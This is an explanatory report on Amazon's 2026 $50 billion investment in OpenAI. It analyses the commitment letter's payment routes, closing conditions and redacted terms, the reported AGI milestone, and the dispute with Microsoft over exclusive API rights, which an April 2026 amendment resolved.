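# Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI: the early final payment, the stake of about 5% and the AWS agreements (2026)

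## The companies, the funding round and the terms needed to follow the deal

Amazon, the American online retailer and cloud computing company, invested $50 billion in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, during the first seven months of 2026. It paid $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second and the last $21.3 billion between June 30 and July 31, when it disclosed the payments, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. In return, Amazon received preferred shares that press reports equate to about 5% of OpenAI. The investment was part of a package announced on February 27, in which OpenAI also agreed to rent far more computing power from Amazon and to let Amazon distribute some of its products.

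News of the last payment spread on August 1. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Amazon полностью закрыла сделку с OpenAI на $50 млрд* on the Russian technology site iXBT, gave the usual account that Amazon had transferred the remaining $35 billion ahead of schedule and that its cloud business would be the exclusive outside cloud provider for Frontier, OpenAI's platform on which businesses build, deploy and manage teams of AI agents. Much of this account needs checking. Reports that date the completion to August mistake the date of the news for the date of the payment. "Ahead of schedule" implies a timetable, but the contract let Amazon choose when to pay until certain events obliged it to. The 5% figure for Amazon's stake comes from the press, and Amazon declined to comment on it, as 张 noted in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic* when summarizing the Financial Times's report. The exclusivity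 covers only the distribution of Frontier by outside cloud companies, and OpenAI still buys computing power from several of Amazon's competitors.

### The companies

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In late October 2025, regulators in California and Delaware allowed it to adopt a new structure that makes it easier to raise capital and earn a profit, according to *OpenAI signs $38 billion deal to power AI tools* (2025), an Associated Press report in Fortune. OpenAI Group PBC now runs the business and develops ChatGPT, and it is the company whose shares Amazon bought. PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the board of OpenAI Group PBC and owns a large part of it. *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the February funding, valued the Foundation's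 stake at more than $180 billion. When news reports mention OpenAI's shares or valuation, they mean those of OpenAI Group PBC.

OpenAI is growing fast but losing money. It lost $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $12.5 billion, according to *OpenAI secures US$110bn as Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank go all-in* (2026) in IFR, a trade journal on capital markets. IFR expected losses of more than $200 billion over the following four years as OpenAI builds up its computing capacity. OpenAI raised so much at once because it needed cash for this expansion.

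Amazon has no such problem. For the second quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported net sales of $200.6 billion and operating income of $27.5 billion, so its whole investment in OpenAI equals a little less than two quarters' operating income. The part of Amazon most relevant to the deal is Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, storage and software from its data centers. AWS's sales grew 37% in that quarter, and its annualized revenue was $169 billion. Amazon also designs its own AI chip, Trainium, as an alternative to chips from Nvidia, the dominant supplier. Amazon has also committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival and the maker of the Claude models, and had paid in $18 billion of that by mid-2026, according to 张's summary.

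### Shares, valuations and filings

Amazon bought Series C preferred stock in OpenAI. Preferred stock carries rights that common stock, a company's ordinary shares, does not, typically the right to be repaid before common shareholders if the company is sold or winds up. Young companies usually sell preferred stock to outside investors. The Series C shares convert into common stock if OpenAI completes an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange, or a comparable event. Amazon then expects a customary lock-up, a period during which it may not sell its shares. These terms appear in Amazon's quarterly report, which 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资* summarized in Chinese.

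Investors in very large rounds often agree on a price at the start and pay in parts, either on fixed dates or when certain events happen. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026) lists 21,812,252 shares for the first $15 billion and 50,895,254 more for the other $35 billion. Both work out at about $688 a share, so in July Amazon still paid the February price. Amazon promised to buy the additional $35 billion of shares in a contract called the commitment letter. Either a stock market listing or a partly secret milestone would oblige it to make the purchase.

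A pre-money valuation is what a company and its new investors agree the company is worth before the new money comes in. The post-money valuation adds that money. For example, if an investor puts $20 million into a company with a pre-money valuation of $80 million, the post-money valuation is $100 million and the investor owns 20%. These valuations are less precise than a stock market price because they normally apply the price of the newest shares to all the others, although older shares may carry weaker rights and nobody has offered to buy the whole company at that price.

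Dilution is the fall in a shareholder's percentage when a company issues new shares to other people. Someone with 10 of a company's 100 shares owns 10%, but if the company sells 25 new shares to others, those 10 shares become 8% of the total. The holding may well be worth more, since the company now has the buyers' cash and perhaps a higher share price. OpenAI sold more stock after Amazon had finished paying, so any percentage given for Amazon's stake needs a date.

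Companies listed in the United States report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on standard forms. An 8-K reports a single important event, and Amazon filed one on February 27, 2026 to disclose the commitment letter. A 10-Q covers a quarter, and Amazon disclosed in the one it filed on July 31 that it had paid the full amount. OpenAI has no listed shares and files neither form, so outsiders have to look for information about it in its investors' filings. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) shows how to do this, using Anthropic as the example. Calcbench, a financial data firm, searched Amazon's 10-Q of April 30 for "Anthropic" and found the most useful passage in a footnote headed "Non-Marketable Securities", where Amazon reported that some of its Anthropic loan notes had been converted into nonvoting preferred stock.

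### From a cloud contract to an investment

OpenAI was Amazon's customer before Amazon became a shareholder. On November 3, 2025, the companies announced a seven-year, $38 billion contract for OpenAI to run its systems in AWS data centers on "hundreds of thousands" of Nvidia chips. Amazon aimed to have all the capacity running before the end of 2026, with room to expand from 2027. Amazon's shares rose 4% on the news. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until early 2025. Less than a week before the AWS announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI revised their partnership, but Microsoft kept rights that would complicate Amazon's later deal.

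There was already some doubt about how OpenAI would pay. The Associated Press counted more than $1 trillion in obligations the company had taken on for data centers and chips, without making a profit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that revenue was rising steeply and that the company was making "a forward bet" on further growth.

Six weeks later, on December 17, Bloomberg's *OpenAI in Talks to Raise $10 Billion From Amazon, Use Its Chips* (2025) reported preliminary discussions about an Amazon investment of at least $10 billion, at a valuation above $500 billion. OpenAI might also adopt Amazon's Trainium chips, which would be new and important for Amazon because the November contract had been about Nvidia's chips. Roytburg (2025), in *Experts say Amazon is playing the long game*, asked two industry analysts what each side wanted. Anshel Sag of Moor Insights & Strategy thought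 OpenAI wanted computing power from as many sources as possible while demand for AI chips exceeded supply. He said Amazon would get "a huge validation" of its chips if OpenAI used them at any scale. He considered Anthropic, Amazon's existing showcase, a weaker one because it had turned to Trainium largely for lack of Nvidia chips.

Charles Fitzgerald, a cloud infrastructure investor who once worked at Microsoft, doubted that OpenAI had the cash for the $38 billion contract and thought that Amazon's investment would fill the gap. He also saw a bargaining motive, since OpenAI could use a foothold at Amazon to press Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle for better terms.

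The deal that emerged on February 27, 2026, ten weeks after those reports, was five times as large as the minimum discussed in December. OpenAI's pre-money valuation was now $730 billion, almost 50% higher than the $500 billion in Bloomberg's report.

### The 2026 funding round

Amazon's investment was part of a $110 billion round that OpenAI announced on February 27. Amazon was to supply $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that was already one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, were to supply $30 billion each. Close to three quarters of the total was therefore to come from Amazon and Nvidia, which sell OpenAI its computing power. Nvidia's investment also came with an order, under which OpenAI is to use 3 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity for inference (running finished models for users) and 2 gigawatts for training new models. The industry measures data center size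 in gigawatts, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. IFR pointed out that Nvidia had earlier spoken of investing $100 billion and seemed to have retreated from that.

Other investors joined in March. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) reported on March 24 that OpenAI was close to raising about $10 billion more, with the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, D. E. Shaw Ventures, TPG and T. Rowe Price leading that part of the round. When the round closed on March 31, OpenAI (2026) reported a total of $122 billion and a post-money valuation of $852 billion, which is the February figure of $730 billion plus the new money. Microsoft also invested, but OpenAI did not give the amount in its announcement. Many asset managers took part, including BlackRock, Fidelity and the Singaporean state investor Temasek.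 OpenAI also raised over $3 billion from individuals through their banks, the first time it had done so.

The $122 billion was "committed capital", and some of it was far from certain at the time. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) noted that $35 billion of Amazon's share depended on a listing or a technological milestone. SoftBank expected to pay in stages, and IFR reported that SoftBank was talking to banks about borrowing $10 billion or more.

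IFR called the round "undoubtedly" the largest capital raise ever seen. The Wall Street Journal called it, more narrowly, the largest funding round in Silicon Valley's history, according to Wealth Professional's *OpenAI’s mega raise tests how much AI hype money can buy*. It was easily the largest private round. The previous record was OpenAI's own round of a little over $40 billion in 2025, which had overtaken the $14 billion that the Chinese payments company Ant Group raised in 2018, according to Sharecast News (2026). Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 had just become the second largest. Without Amazon's conditional $35 billion, OpenAI's new round would still have totaled $87 billion, about twice the old record.

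The March round's record appears to stand as of early December 2026, although later rounds have set higher valuations. In May Anthropic raised money at a valuation just short of $1 trillion, passing OpenAI's $852 billion, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *What's rarer than a unicorn?*. OpenAI's next round followed in November. The company had postponed its IPO and at first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but scaled the plan back when AI shares fell sharply, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 金融界's *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026). Reuters's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) confirmed the first installment of $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. By November 12 the total had reached $15 billion, according to a CNBC report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion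 Valuation* (2026). Bloomberg's sources expected it to reach $20 billion at most, a sixth of what OpenAI raised in March.

### The February 27 package

The December reports had mentioned money and chips. The joint press release that Amazon published in February also described products that the two companies would build and sell together.

| Part of the package | What the companies announced |
|---|---|
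| Shares | Amazon invests $50 billion in OpenAI: $15 billion first, $35 billion "when certain conditions are met" |
| Cloud contract | The $38 billion AWS contract of November 2025 grows by $100 billion over eight years |
| Trainium | OpenAI uses about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity through AWS, on the Trainium3 chip and on Trainium4, due from 2027 |
| Frontier | AWS becomes the "exclusive third-party cloud distribution provider" of OpenAI's platform for teams of AI agents |
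| Stateful Runtime Environment | OpenAI and AWS build a service in which AI agents keep context and memory between steps; AWS customers get it through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for using AI models |
| Custom models | OpenAI and Amazon adapt OpenAI's models for Amazon's own customer-facing products, alongside Amazon's Nova models |

The Trainium commitment is part of the $100 billion expansion, so the two rows describe the same spending and do not add up.

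The deal described in the press release consists of several contracts. Amazon agreed to buy the first $15 billion of shares under the same purchase agreement as the other investors in the round, and the remaining $35 billion under a commitment letter. Affiliates of the two companies also signed a commercial arrangement for cloud services and a Joint Collaboration Agreement, which makes services based on OpenAI's models available to Amazon and on AWS. Amazon attached only the commitment letter to its 8-K and blacked out some of the passages that set the conditions for payment.

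## Reading the contract behind the $35 billion commitment

The commitment letter is about 15 pages long and has three parties. In the published copy, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), OpenAI Group PBC agrees to sell the shares and Amazon.com NV Investment Holdings LLC, a wholly owned subsidiary of Amazon, agrees to buy them. Amazon.com, Inc. signed only to guarantee its subsidiary's promises. The exact sum is $34,999,999,447.98 because the share price does not divide evenly into $35 billion, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. The letter does not cover the first $15 billion, which Amazon had to pay on March 31.

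### Three routes to payment

Until OpenAI went public, Amazon could buy all or any part of the shares at any time, "in its sole discretion". It only had to give OpenAI written notice, which could be an email, and the purchase would follow on the sixth business day. This right did not depend on any milestone. OpenAI could postpone a purchase by up to 20 business days for reasonable regulatory reasons, but not if it had already signed an agreement to sell itself or told Amazon that it was going public.

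The price was the same on every route, even if OpenAI's value changed. Amazon therefore held something close to a call option, which is a right to buy at a fixed price until a certain date. Amazon could still buy at the February price if OpenAI's value doubled, and it could hold back if the value fell, unless OpenAI had gained the right to demand the money. OpenAI would gain that right in either of two situations.

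One was a Mandatory Funding Event, the milestone whose definition Amazon blacked out. OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days, and Amazon had to buy all the remaining shares five business days after receiving the notice. Amazon might have had to pay $35 billion within seven business days of the milestone. If OpenAI sent its notice late, Amazon still had to pay, but got an extra day for each day of delay.

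The other was a stock market listing. A company going public in the United States must publicly file a registration statement, Form S-1, but can first submit a draft confidentially. Under the letter, OpenAI had to send Amazon a Public Listing Notice after the confidential filing and at least six weeks before it expected to list. Amazon then had to buy all the remaining shares on the later of two dates: four weeks after the notice, or five business days after OpenAI publicly filed its S-1.

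Suppose that Amazon had bought none of these shares by the autumn of 2026, and that OpenAI sent its notice on Monday, September 14. The earliest listing date OpenAI could then have planned for was Monday, October 26. Four weeks after the notice is Monday, October 12, which is Columbus Day. Banks in New York may close on that day, so it does not count as a business day, and a period that ends on such a day runs on to the next business day, here Tuesday, October 13. The payment date would then depend on when OpenAI published its S-1:

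- If OpenAI published it on Monday, September 28, five business days later would be October 5. The later of the two dates is October 13, and Amazon would have to pay then.
- If OpenAI published it on Thursday, October 8, the five business days would skip the weekend and the holiday and end on Friday, October 16. Amazon would have to pay on that day.

In both cases OpenAI would have the money before its shares began trading. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), to which the letter is attached, is less exact about the timing. Amazon wrote there that it would have to buy upon OpenAI "consummating" a listing in the United States, which suggests payment on or after the first day of trading.

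The example also shows why OpenAI's confidential IPO filing did not oblige Amazon to pay. Once OpenAI announced the filing in June 2026, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, it could send Amazon a Public Listing Notice. But one of the two possible payment dates runs from the public filing, so no payment would fall due on this route without a public S-1. Amazon would have been worse off if OpenAI had published its S-1, collected the money and then called off the listing, because nothing in the published text would have entitled Amazon to a refund.

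### The closing conditions

Every purchase, on any of the three routes, was subject to closing conditions, meaning things that had to be true on the day the money and the shares changed hands. Most of them protected Amazon, and Amazon could waive those. They were:

- OpenAI's basic statements about itself in the share purchase agreement were still true in all material respects, and any errors in its other statements were too small to do the company serious harm.
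- OpenAI had kept its promises to Amazon under the letter and the related investment contracts, and its chief executive or chief financial officer certified this and the accuracy of the statements.
- The required regulatory approvals were in place, and no law or court order prohibited the purchase.
- OpenAI had not signed an agreement to sell the company.
- OpenAI was not in bankruptcy or any similar proceeding.
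- A condition headed "Specified Event(s)", which Amazon blacked out entirely, was satisfied.
- Two conditions headed "Commercial Agreements", also blacked out, were satisfied.
- Two further conditions in the unpublished share purchase agreement were satisfied.

OpenAI had conditions of its own, which are mostly in that purchase agreement too.

Once OpenAI had signed an agreement to sell itself, the contract no longer required Amazon to buy its remaining shares, but still allowed it to if the purchase closed at least two business days before the sale. OpenAI had to notify Amazon at least seven business days before the sale's expected closing date. Amazon could therefore buy the shares at the February price and profit if OpenAI's buyer was offering more, or keep its money if the buyer was offering less.

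A missing regulatory approval or an unsatisfied Specified Event condition would only have delayed a purchase. Amazon would have bought the shares five business days after the obstacle was removed, if all other conditions were met on that day. If the law allowed Amazon to buy only some of the shares, it had to buy those, and the rest remained part of the commitment.

Such a delay could have lasted until after the listing. In the example above, suppose that an approval was missing on October 16, that OpenAI listed on October 26 and that the approval arrived on Monday, November 16. Amazon would have bought on November 23, and OpenAI would have sold it publicly traded common stock instead of Series C preferred stock, at the same effective price. Amazon would have had an immediate paper gain or loss, depending on whether the market price was above or below the February price.

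### How the commitment could end

The obligations of both sides would end at the earliest of four points:

1. Amazon had paid the full amount and received all the shares.
2. One of the parties had validly terminated the Joint Collaboration Agreement between AWS and OpenAI.
3. Twelve months had passed since a listing, if a Specified Event had occurred before the listing and had still not ended.
4. December 31, 2028 had arrived.

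The last of these was an expiry date at the end of 2028. If neither the milestone nor a listing had happened by then, Amazon could have kept whatever part of the $35 billion it had not yet chosen to invest, but it would have lost its right to buy at the February price.

The link to the Joint Collaboration Agreement made the investment depend on the commercial partnership. If that agreement ended early, OpenAI would lose its claim to any money not yet paid, and Amazon would lose its option. GeekWire pointed out that outsiders cannot tell how either side could end the agreement, because the companies have not published it. Without those terms, it is impossible to judge how firm the $35 billion commitment was, because a company that could easily end the agreement could also easily end the commitment.

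### Guarantee, remedies and dilution

OpenAI's direct counterparty was a holding company, and such companies may have few assets of their own, so Amazon.com, Inc. guaranteed payment "irrevocably and unconditionally". The guarantee covers payment and performance, "not merely" collection, so OpenAI could have demanded the money from the parent company without first trying to recover it from the subsidiary.

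If either side broke the contract, the other could ask a Delaware court to order the purchase or sale to go ahead (specific performance). It could also claim damages, up to the part of the $35 billion that Amazon had not yet paid. For example, if Amazon had bought $10 billion of the shares and then refused to buy more, OpenAI could have recovered at most $25 billion. The cap does not apply to intentional fraud or willful misconduct, or to claims under the companies' commercial contracts. The letter also protects Amazon, but not OpenAI, from liability for the other side's lost profits and other indirect losses.

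The letter includes limited protection against dilution. Each Series C preferred share has a conversion price, which determines how many common shares it converts into. A preferred share bought for $100 converts into one common share if the conversion price is $100, and into 1.25 if it falls to $80. Clauses of this type usually lower the conversion price when a company later sells stock for less than earlier investors paid. Under the letter, the shares Amazon had not yet bought would receive any such adjustment as if Amazon already owned them, so it would not lose this protection by waiting. The formula is in a separate document that Amazon did not attach.

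When a company sells new shares at a higher price, clauses like this normally leave the conversion price unchanged, and earlier investors' percentages fall.

### The blacked-out passages

US securities rules allow companies to leave some confidential terms out of the contracts they file. A note at the top of the letter gives Amazon's grounds: the omitted information "is not material" and is of a type that Amazon treats as private. Apart from email addresses, Amazon removed the following:

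| Blacked-out passage | What the rest of the letter reveals about it |
|---|---|
| Definition of "Mandatory Funding Event" | OpenAI would know of it quickly enough to report it within two business days |
| Some words at the end of the clause that obliges Amazon to pay after that event | They follow the duty to buy all the remaining shares, and may qualify it |
| Definitions of "Specified Event" and "Specified Event Termination", and the closing condition about them | The event can begin and end, and can hold up a purchase |
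| Two closing conditions headed "Commercial Agreements" | Only the heading |
| Definition of "Material Breach" | The term appears nowhere else in the visible text |
| Definition of "Specified Regulatory Approval" | The approval is one that the lawful sale of the shares requires |

The contract defines "Material Breach", so the term must appear somewhere in the blacked-out text, most likely in the conditions headed "Commercial Agreements". If so, Amazon could probably have refused to pay while OpenAI was seriously breaching its contracts with AWS.

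A Specified Event seems to be an obstacle that lasts for some time. OpenAI had to report such an event within two business days of its senior managers learning of it, and report its end in the same way. The letter allows for an event that continues for more than a year after a listing. A lawsuit or an official investigation would fit this description, but so would other things, and the visible text does not show which is meant.

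### The reported AGI milestone

Two days before the companies signed, The Information's *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* reported that the milestone for the $35 billion could be OpenAI either going public or reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches human abilities across a wide range of tasks. The article cited three people involved who had communicated with OpenAI executives. The terms were still under negotiation at the time. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, as Sharma noted in *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*.

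The letter and the 8-K confirm the parts of this account that outsiders can check, namely the split into $15 billion and $35 billion and the role of a listing. The sources evidently knew the draft terms, which makes the rest of their account more credible, although the companies may have changed the milestone in the last two days. Later press descriptions are similar but vaguer. Bloomberg wrote in March of a technological milestone, and the Financial Times, according to 张's summary, described a major AI breakthrough. Neither is clearly independent of the original report.

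On the day of the signing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC (2026) in a joint interview with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that OpenAI was not doing new deals that "stop when AGI gets reached". This seemed to contradict the report, and GeekWire took it as a signal that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause.

That reading goes further than Altman did. The interviewer, Andrew Ross Sorkin, had asked whether the new deals contained "AGI term limits" like those in OpenAI's older contract with Microsoft, which gave Microsoft certain rights that would end once OpenAI reached AGI. The software developer Simon Willison, who has traced the history of that clause, quotes a 2025 version under which Microsoft's exclusive access to some of OpenAI's technology lasted until AGI and an independent panel had to verify any claim that OpenAI had reached it. Altman was therefore denying that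 the new deals would end at AGI. Meeting the milestone in the commitment letter would instead require Amazon to pay, so he could truthfully have given the same answer whether or not that milestone was AGI.

The rest of the interview does not settle the question either. Sorkin asked Jassy what the conditions for the $35 billion meant, and Jassy said only that the money would come "when certain milestones are met". When Sorkin asked Altman about the conditions, Altman talked about going public and mentioned no technical goal.

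If the milestone was AGI, the contract must have contained a more precise test than the word. Altman said in the same interview that people now define AGI in different ways, and a vague concept cannot start a two-day deadline for giving notice. The test might have been a list of capabilities, a panel's verdict or a commercial result. Amazon's 8-K used the plural "specified milestones", so the test may have had several parts. The evidence shows only that the milestone probably concerned technical progress and that OpenAI and Amazon may have called it AGI.

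### What "ahead of schedule" means

Under the letter, Amazon could invest the $35 billion without waiting for the milestone or a listing. The most common mistake about the letter is to think Amazon had to wait, and the companies encouraged it. In the joint press release that Amazon published, the $35 billion was to follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met", and Jassy's answer on CNBC gave the same impression. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon invests $50 billion in OpenAI* accordingly told readers that the investment would remain at $15 billion until OpenAI went public or reached AGI, with no known timeline for either.

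The misunderstanding persisted after the final payment. In *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment*, Drecksler (2026) noted that Amazon had not disclosed which milestones "released the money". But the milestone and the listing determined when Amazon had to pay, and until a listing it could pay earlier without meeting a milestone. Amazon said this in its 8-K on the day it signed the letter and again in its next quarterly report, in a passage that Calcbench quoted.

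The press release was partly right, because the closing conditions did apply to voluntary purchases. For example, Amazon could not have bought shares if a court order prohibited it. But Amazon could waive most of the other conditions, and none of the visible ones required OpenAI to reach a technical goal or go public.

If neither the milestone nor a listing had occurred, as 张 reported from the Financial Times, Amazon paid before it had to, and "ahead of schedule" is accurate only in that sense. The letter set no date for voluntary purchases, and December 31, 2028 was when the commitment would lapse. The only timetable the companies announced for the $35 billion was "the coming months", and Amazon made the last payment about five months after the announcement.

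## Checking whether OpenAI's contract with Microsoft allowed the deal

OpenAI could grant Amazon only what it had not promised to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in 2019 and another $10 billion in early 2023. Microsoft held exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and to part of its cloud business. The two companies rewrote those rights in October 2025 and again in April 2026, and OpenAI signed the Amazon deal in between. They have published only summaries of their contract, which show fairly clearly where the Amazon deal overlapped with Microsoft's rights, but not who would have won in court.

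### What Microsoft held after October 2025

According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft considering suing OpenAI over Altman's recent deal with Amazon, report claims*, Microsoft was originally OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but a right of first refusal had replaced that exclusivity. Under this right, OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the chance to supply new computing capacity before buying it from anyone else.

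The agreement of October 28, 2025 accompanied OpenAI's restructuring. Microsoft (2025) put its stake in the new OpenAI Group PBC at roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. The stake would have been 32.5% without the funding rounds OpenAI had recently completed, and the 2026 round diluted it further.

Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in that agreement, and OpenAI in turn agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Six days later, OpenAI and Amazon announced their $38 billion cloud contract. The Azure purchase is almost twice the $138 billion OpenAI has committed to AWS, counting the February 2026 expansion.

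Microsoft's Azure was to remain the only cloud offering OpenAI's application programming interfaces (APIs) until OpenAI reached AGI and an independent panel of experts confirmed it. Businesses mostly use OpenAI's models through these APIs, which let other programs send requests to the models. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products ran through 2032 and was exclusive until AGI.

OpenAI gained some freedom to develop products with other companies, and Amazon's later deal depended on the wording of this provision. Microsoft and OpenAI announced that "API products developed with third parties will be exclusive to Azure," while other products could run on any cloud. They did not define an API product. As an exception, US national security customers could have API access on any cloud. OpenAI could also release some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

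### The joint statement of February 27, 2026

On the day of the Amazon announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement about their partnership (OpenAI, 2026). They said that the new deals changed none of the October terms, that their agreements had "always contemplated" collaborations like the one with Amazon, and that Microsoft was "excited to see" the results.

The companies also said that Azure "remains the exclusive cloud provider of stateless OpenAI APIs". Their October announcement had described the API exclusivity without the word "stateless", though the full contract may have contained that limitation all along. Either way, Microsoft had now publicly agreed to a description that covered only one kind of API, which helped OpenAI's case.

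Other parts of the statement helped Microsoft. Azure would host any stateless API calls to OpenAI's models that resulted from a collaboration between OpenAI and another company, "including Amazon". OpenAI's own products, such as Frontier, would also stay on Azure. Yet Amazon announced on the same day that AWS would be the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reconciles the two: Azure serves customers who buy Frontier from OpenAI, and Amazon Bedrock serves those who buy it from Amazon.

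### Stateless and stateful services

A stateless interface keeps nothing between requests. Suppose a law firm's program sends a model a 20-page lease and asks for a summary. If the program then sends only "make it shorter", the model has no text to shorten. The program must send the lease, the first summary and the new instruction together. Ordinary chatbots work this way too, as Tom's Hardware explains. They seem to remember a conversation because the model processes all of it again with every new question.

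A stateful service stores the context itself. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to check its suppliers' invoices. On Monday the agent finds an invoice $4,000 higher than the order and asks a manager what to do. The manager approves the difference on Thursday. The agent can carry on because the service has kept the invoice, the question and the record of what the agent may pay. The company's software only has to pass on the manager's answer.

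The Stateful Runtime Environment that OpenAI and AWS agreed to build is a service of this second type. It stores agents' memories, their connections to other software and their users' permissions. The design made technical sense because an agent that works through many steps over several days needs its context, and customers would otherwise have to build the storage for it. OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, gave a similar reason in an internal memo, writing that the work with Amazon would lead to "systems that can operate reliably over time".

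But the memo also shows how much OpenAI wanted a way around Microsoft's exclusivity. Dresser called the Microsoft partnership "foundational to our success" but complained that it had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). Many of those enterprises were on Amazon Bedrock. Bickley, an analyst at the research firm Info-Tech, said in Network World's *OpenAI’s $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test* that OpenAI was trying to "exploit a loophole" between stateless and stateful uses of its models. Technical and contractual motives probably both shaped the service.

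### The threatened lawsuit

On March 18, less than three weeks after the joint statement, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon. Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying of the contract, "We will sue them if they breach it." The person doubted that "the creativity of their contractual lawyers" would save Amazon and OpenAI. The companies were in talks to settle the matter before Frontier's launch.

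Microsoft's public comment was milder, but the company did not deny the report. A spokesperson repeated the sentence about stateless APIs from the joint statement and said Microsoft was confident that OpenAI respected "this legal obligation".

Microsoft objected only to the plan to offer Frontier through AWS, not to Amazon's investment. BTW Media pointed out that headlines about a "$50 billion cloud deal" confused the two.

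According to TechSpot, OpenAI argued that Microsoft's exclusive right covered only stateless access to OpenAI's models. It also argued that it could build products with other companies as long as it did not offer them primarily as APIs. The planned service seemed to fit that description. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AWS deal may undermine Microsoft's Azure exclusivity rights* reported that AWS intended to sell tools for customers to build their own AI applications, rather than access to the models themselves.

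Microsoft replied that any such service has to be built on stateless calls. This is a serious technical argument, because a language model does not itself retain Monday's invoice until Thursday. The surrounding software retrieves the stored context and sends it to the model with the new message, as the law firm's program does with its lease. On this view, a stateful service is a stateless service with added storage, and Azure should have hosted the calls to the model.

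It therefore mattered where the models ran. If the service on AWS stored the context but sent each request to a model on Azure, Microsoft would be paid for the usage, as Bickley noted, and would have little reason to object. Microsoft may have had this arrangement in mind when it welcomed the collaboration in February. But according to The Decoder, OpenAI and AWS planned to run the models entirely on Amazon's infrastructure.

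The published wording supports both sides. The October phrase "API products" suggests something a customer buys, and a hidden call inside a larger service is not a product. The February statement refers to API *calls* that result from a collaboration, which could well include hidden ones. It also describes Microsoft's exclusive right as covering stateless APIs that "provide access" to OpenAI's models. Amazon evidently saw a risk in the wording. It reportedly told staff not to say that the service "enables access" to ChatGPT or "calls on" it, and to prefer phrases such as "powered by".

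According to the Financial Times, Microsoft's executives thought the plan would violate the spirit of the agreement "if not the letter". That position is weaker than the threat to sue suggests, since it leaves open whether the wording permitted the deal. Amazon was not a party to Microsoft's contract, so Microsoft would have needed separate grounds to sue it, for example that Amazon had knowingly induced OpenAI to break the contract.

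A lawsuit could also have put Amazon's remaining $35 billion at risk. If a court had blocked the sale of OpenAI's services on AWS, the Joint Collaboration Agreement might have ended, which would also have ended Amazon's commitment.

No lawsuit followed. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Sam Altman met several times to settle the disagreement, according to The Information. Their companies announced an amended contract on April 27.

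### The April 2026 amendment

Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) published the same list of terms. The table compares it with the two earlier descriptions of the contract.

| Term | October 28, 2025 | February 27, 2026 | From April 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to OpenAI's models through APIs | Only on Azure until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Only on Azure for "stateless" APIs | On any cloud |
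| Other products | Non-API products developed with third parties may run on any cloud | OpenAI's own products, including Frontier, stay on Azure | On any cloud |
| Order of release | No rule announced | No rule announced | First on Azure, with an exception |
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Unchanged | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until a panel verifies AGI | Unchanged; they include revenue from partnerships with other clouds | Through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
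| Microsoft's revenue share payments to OpenAI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Ended |
| Role of AGI | Ends the exclusive rights and the revenue share | Unchanged | Revenue share no longer depends on technical progress |
| Computing | $250 billion more from Azure; no right of first refusal | OpenAI may buy more elsewhere | Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner" |

The end of exclusivity settled the argument over stateless and stateful services, because OpenAI may now offer both kinds on any cloud. A day later, Amazon announced that it would sell OpenAI's models, as Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026) reported. AWS could now give customers direct access to the models, which it had previously planned to avoid.

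In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from the OpenAI products it resold on Azure, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). Wes Miller, an analyst at the independent advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026), thought the contract change "should help distract regulators" who were worried about Microsoft locking customers in.

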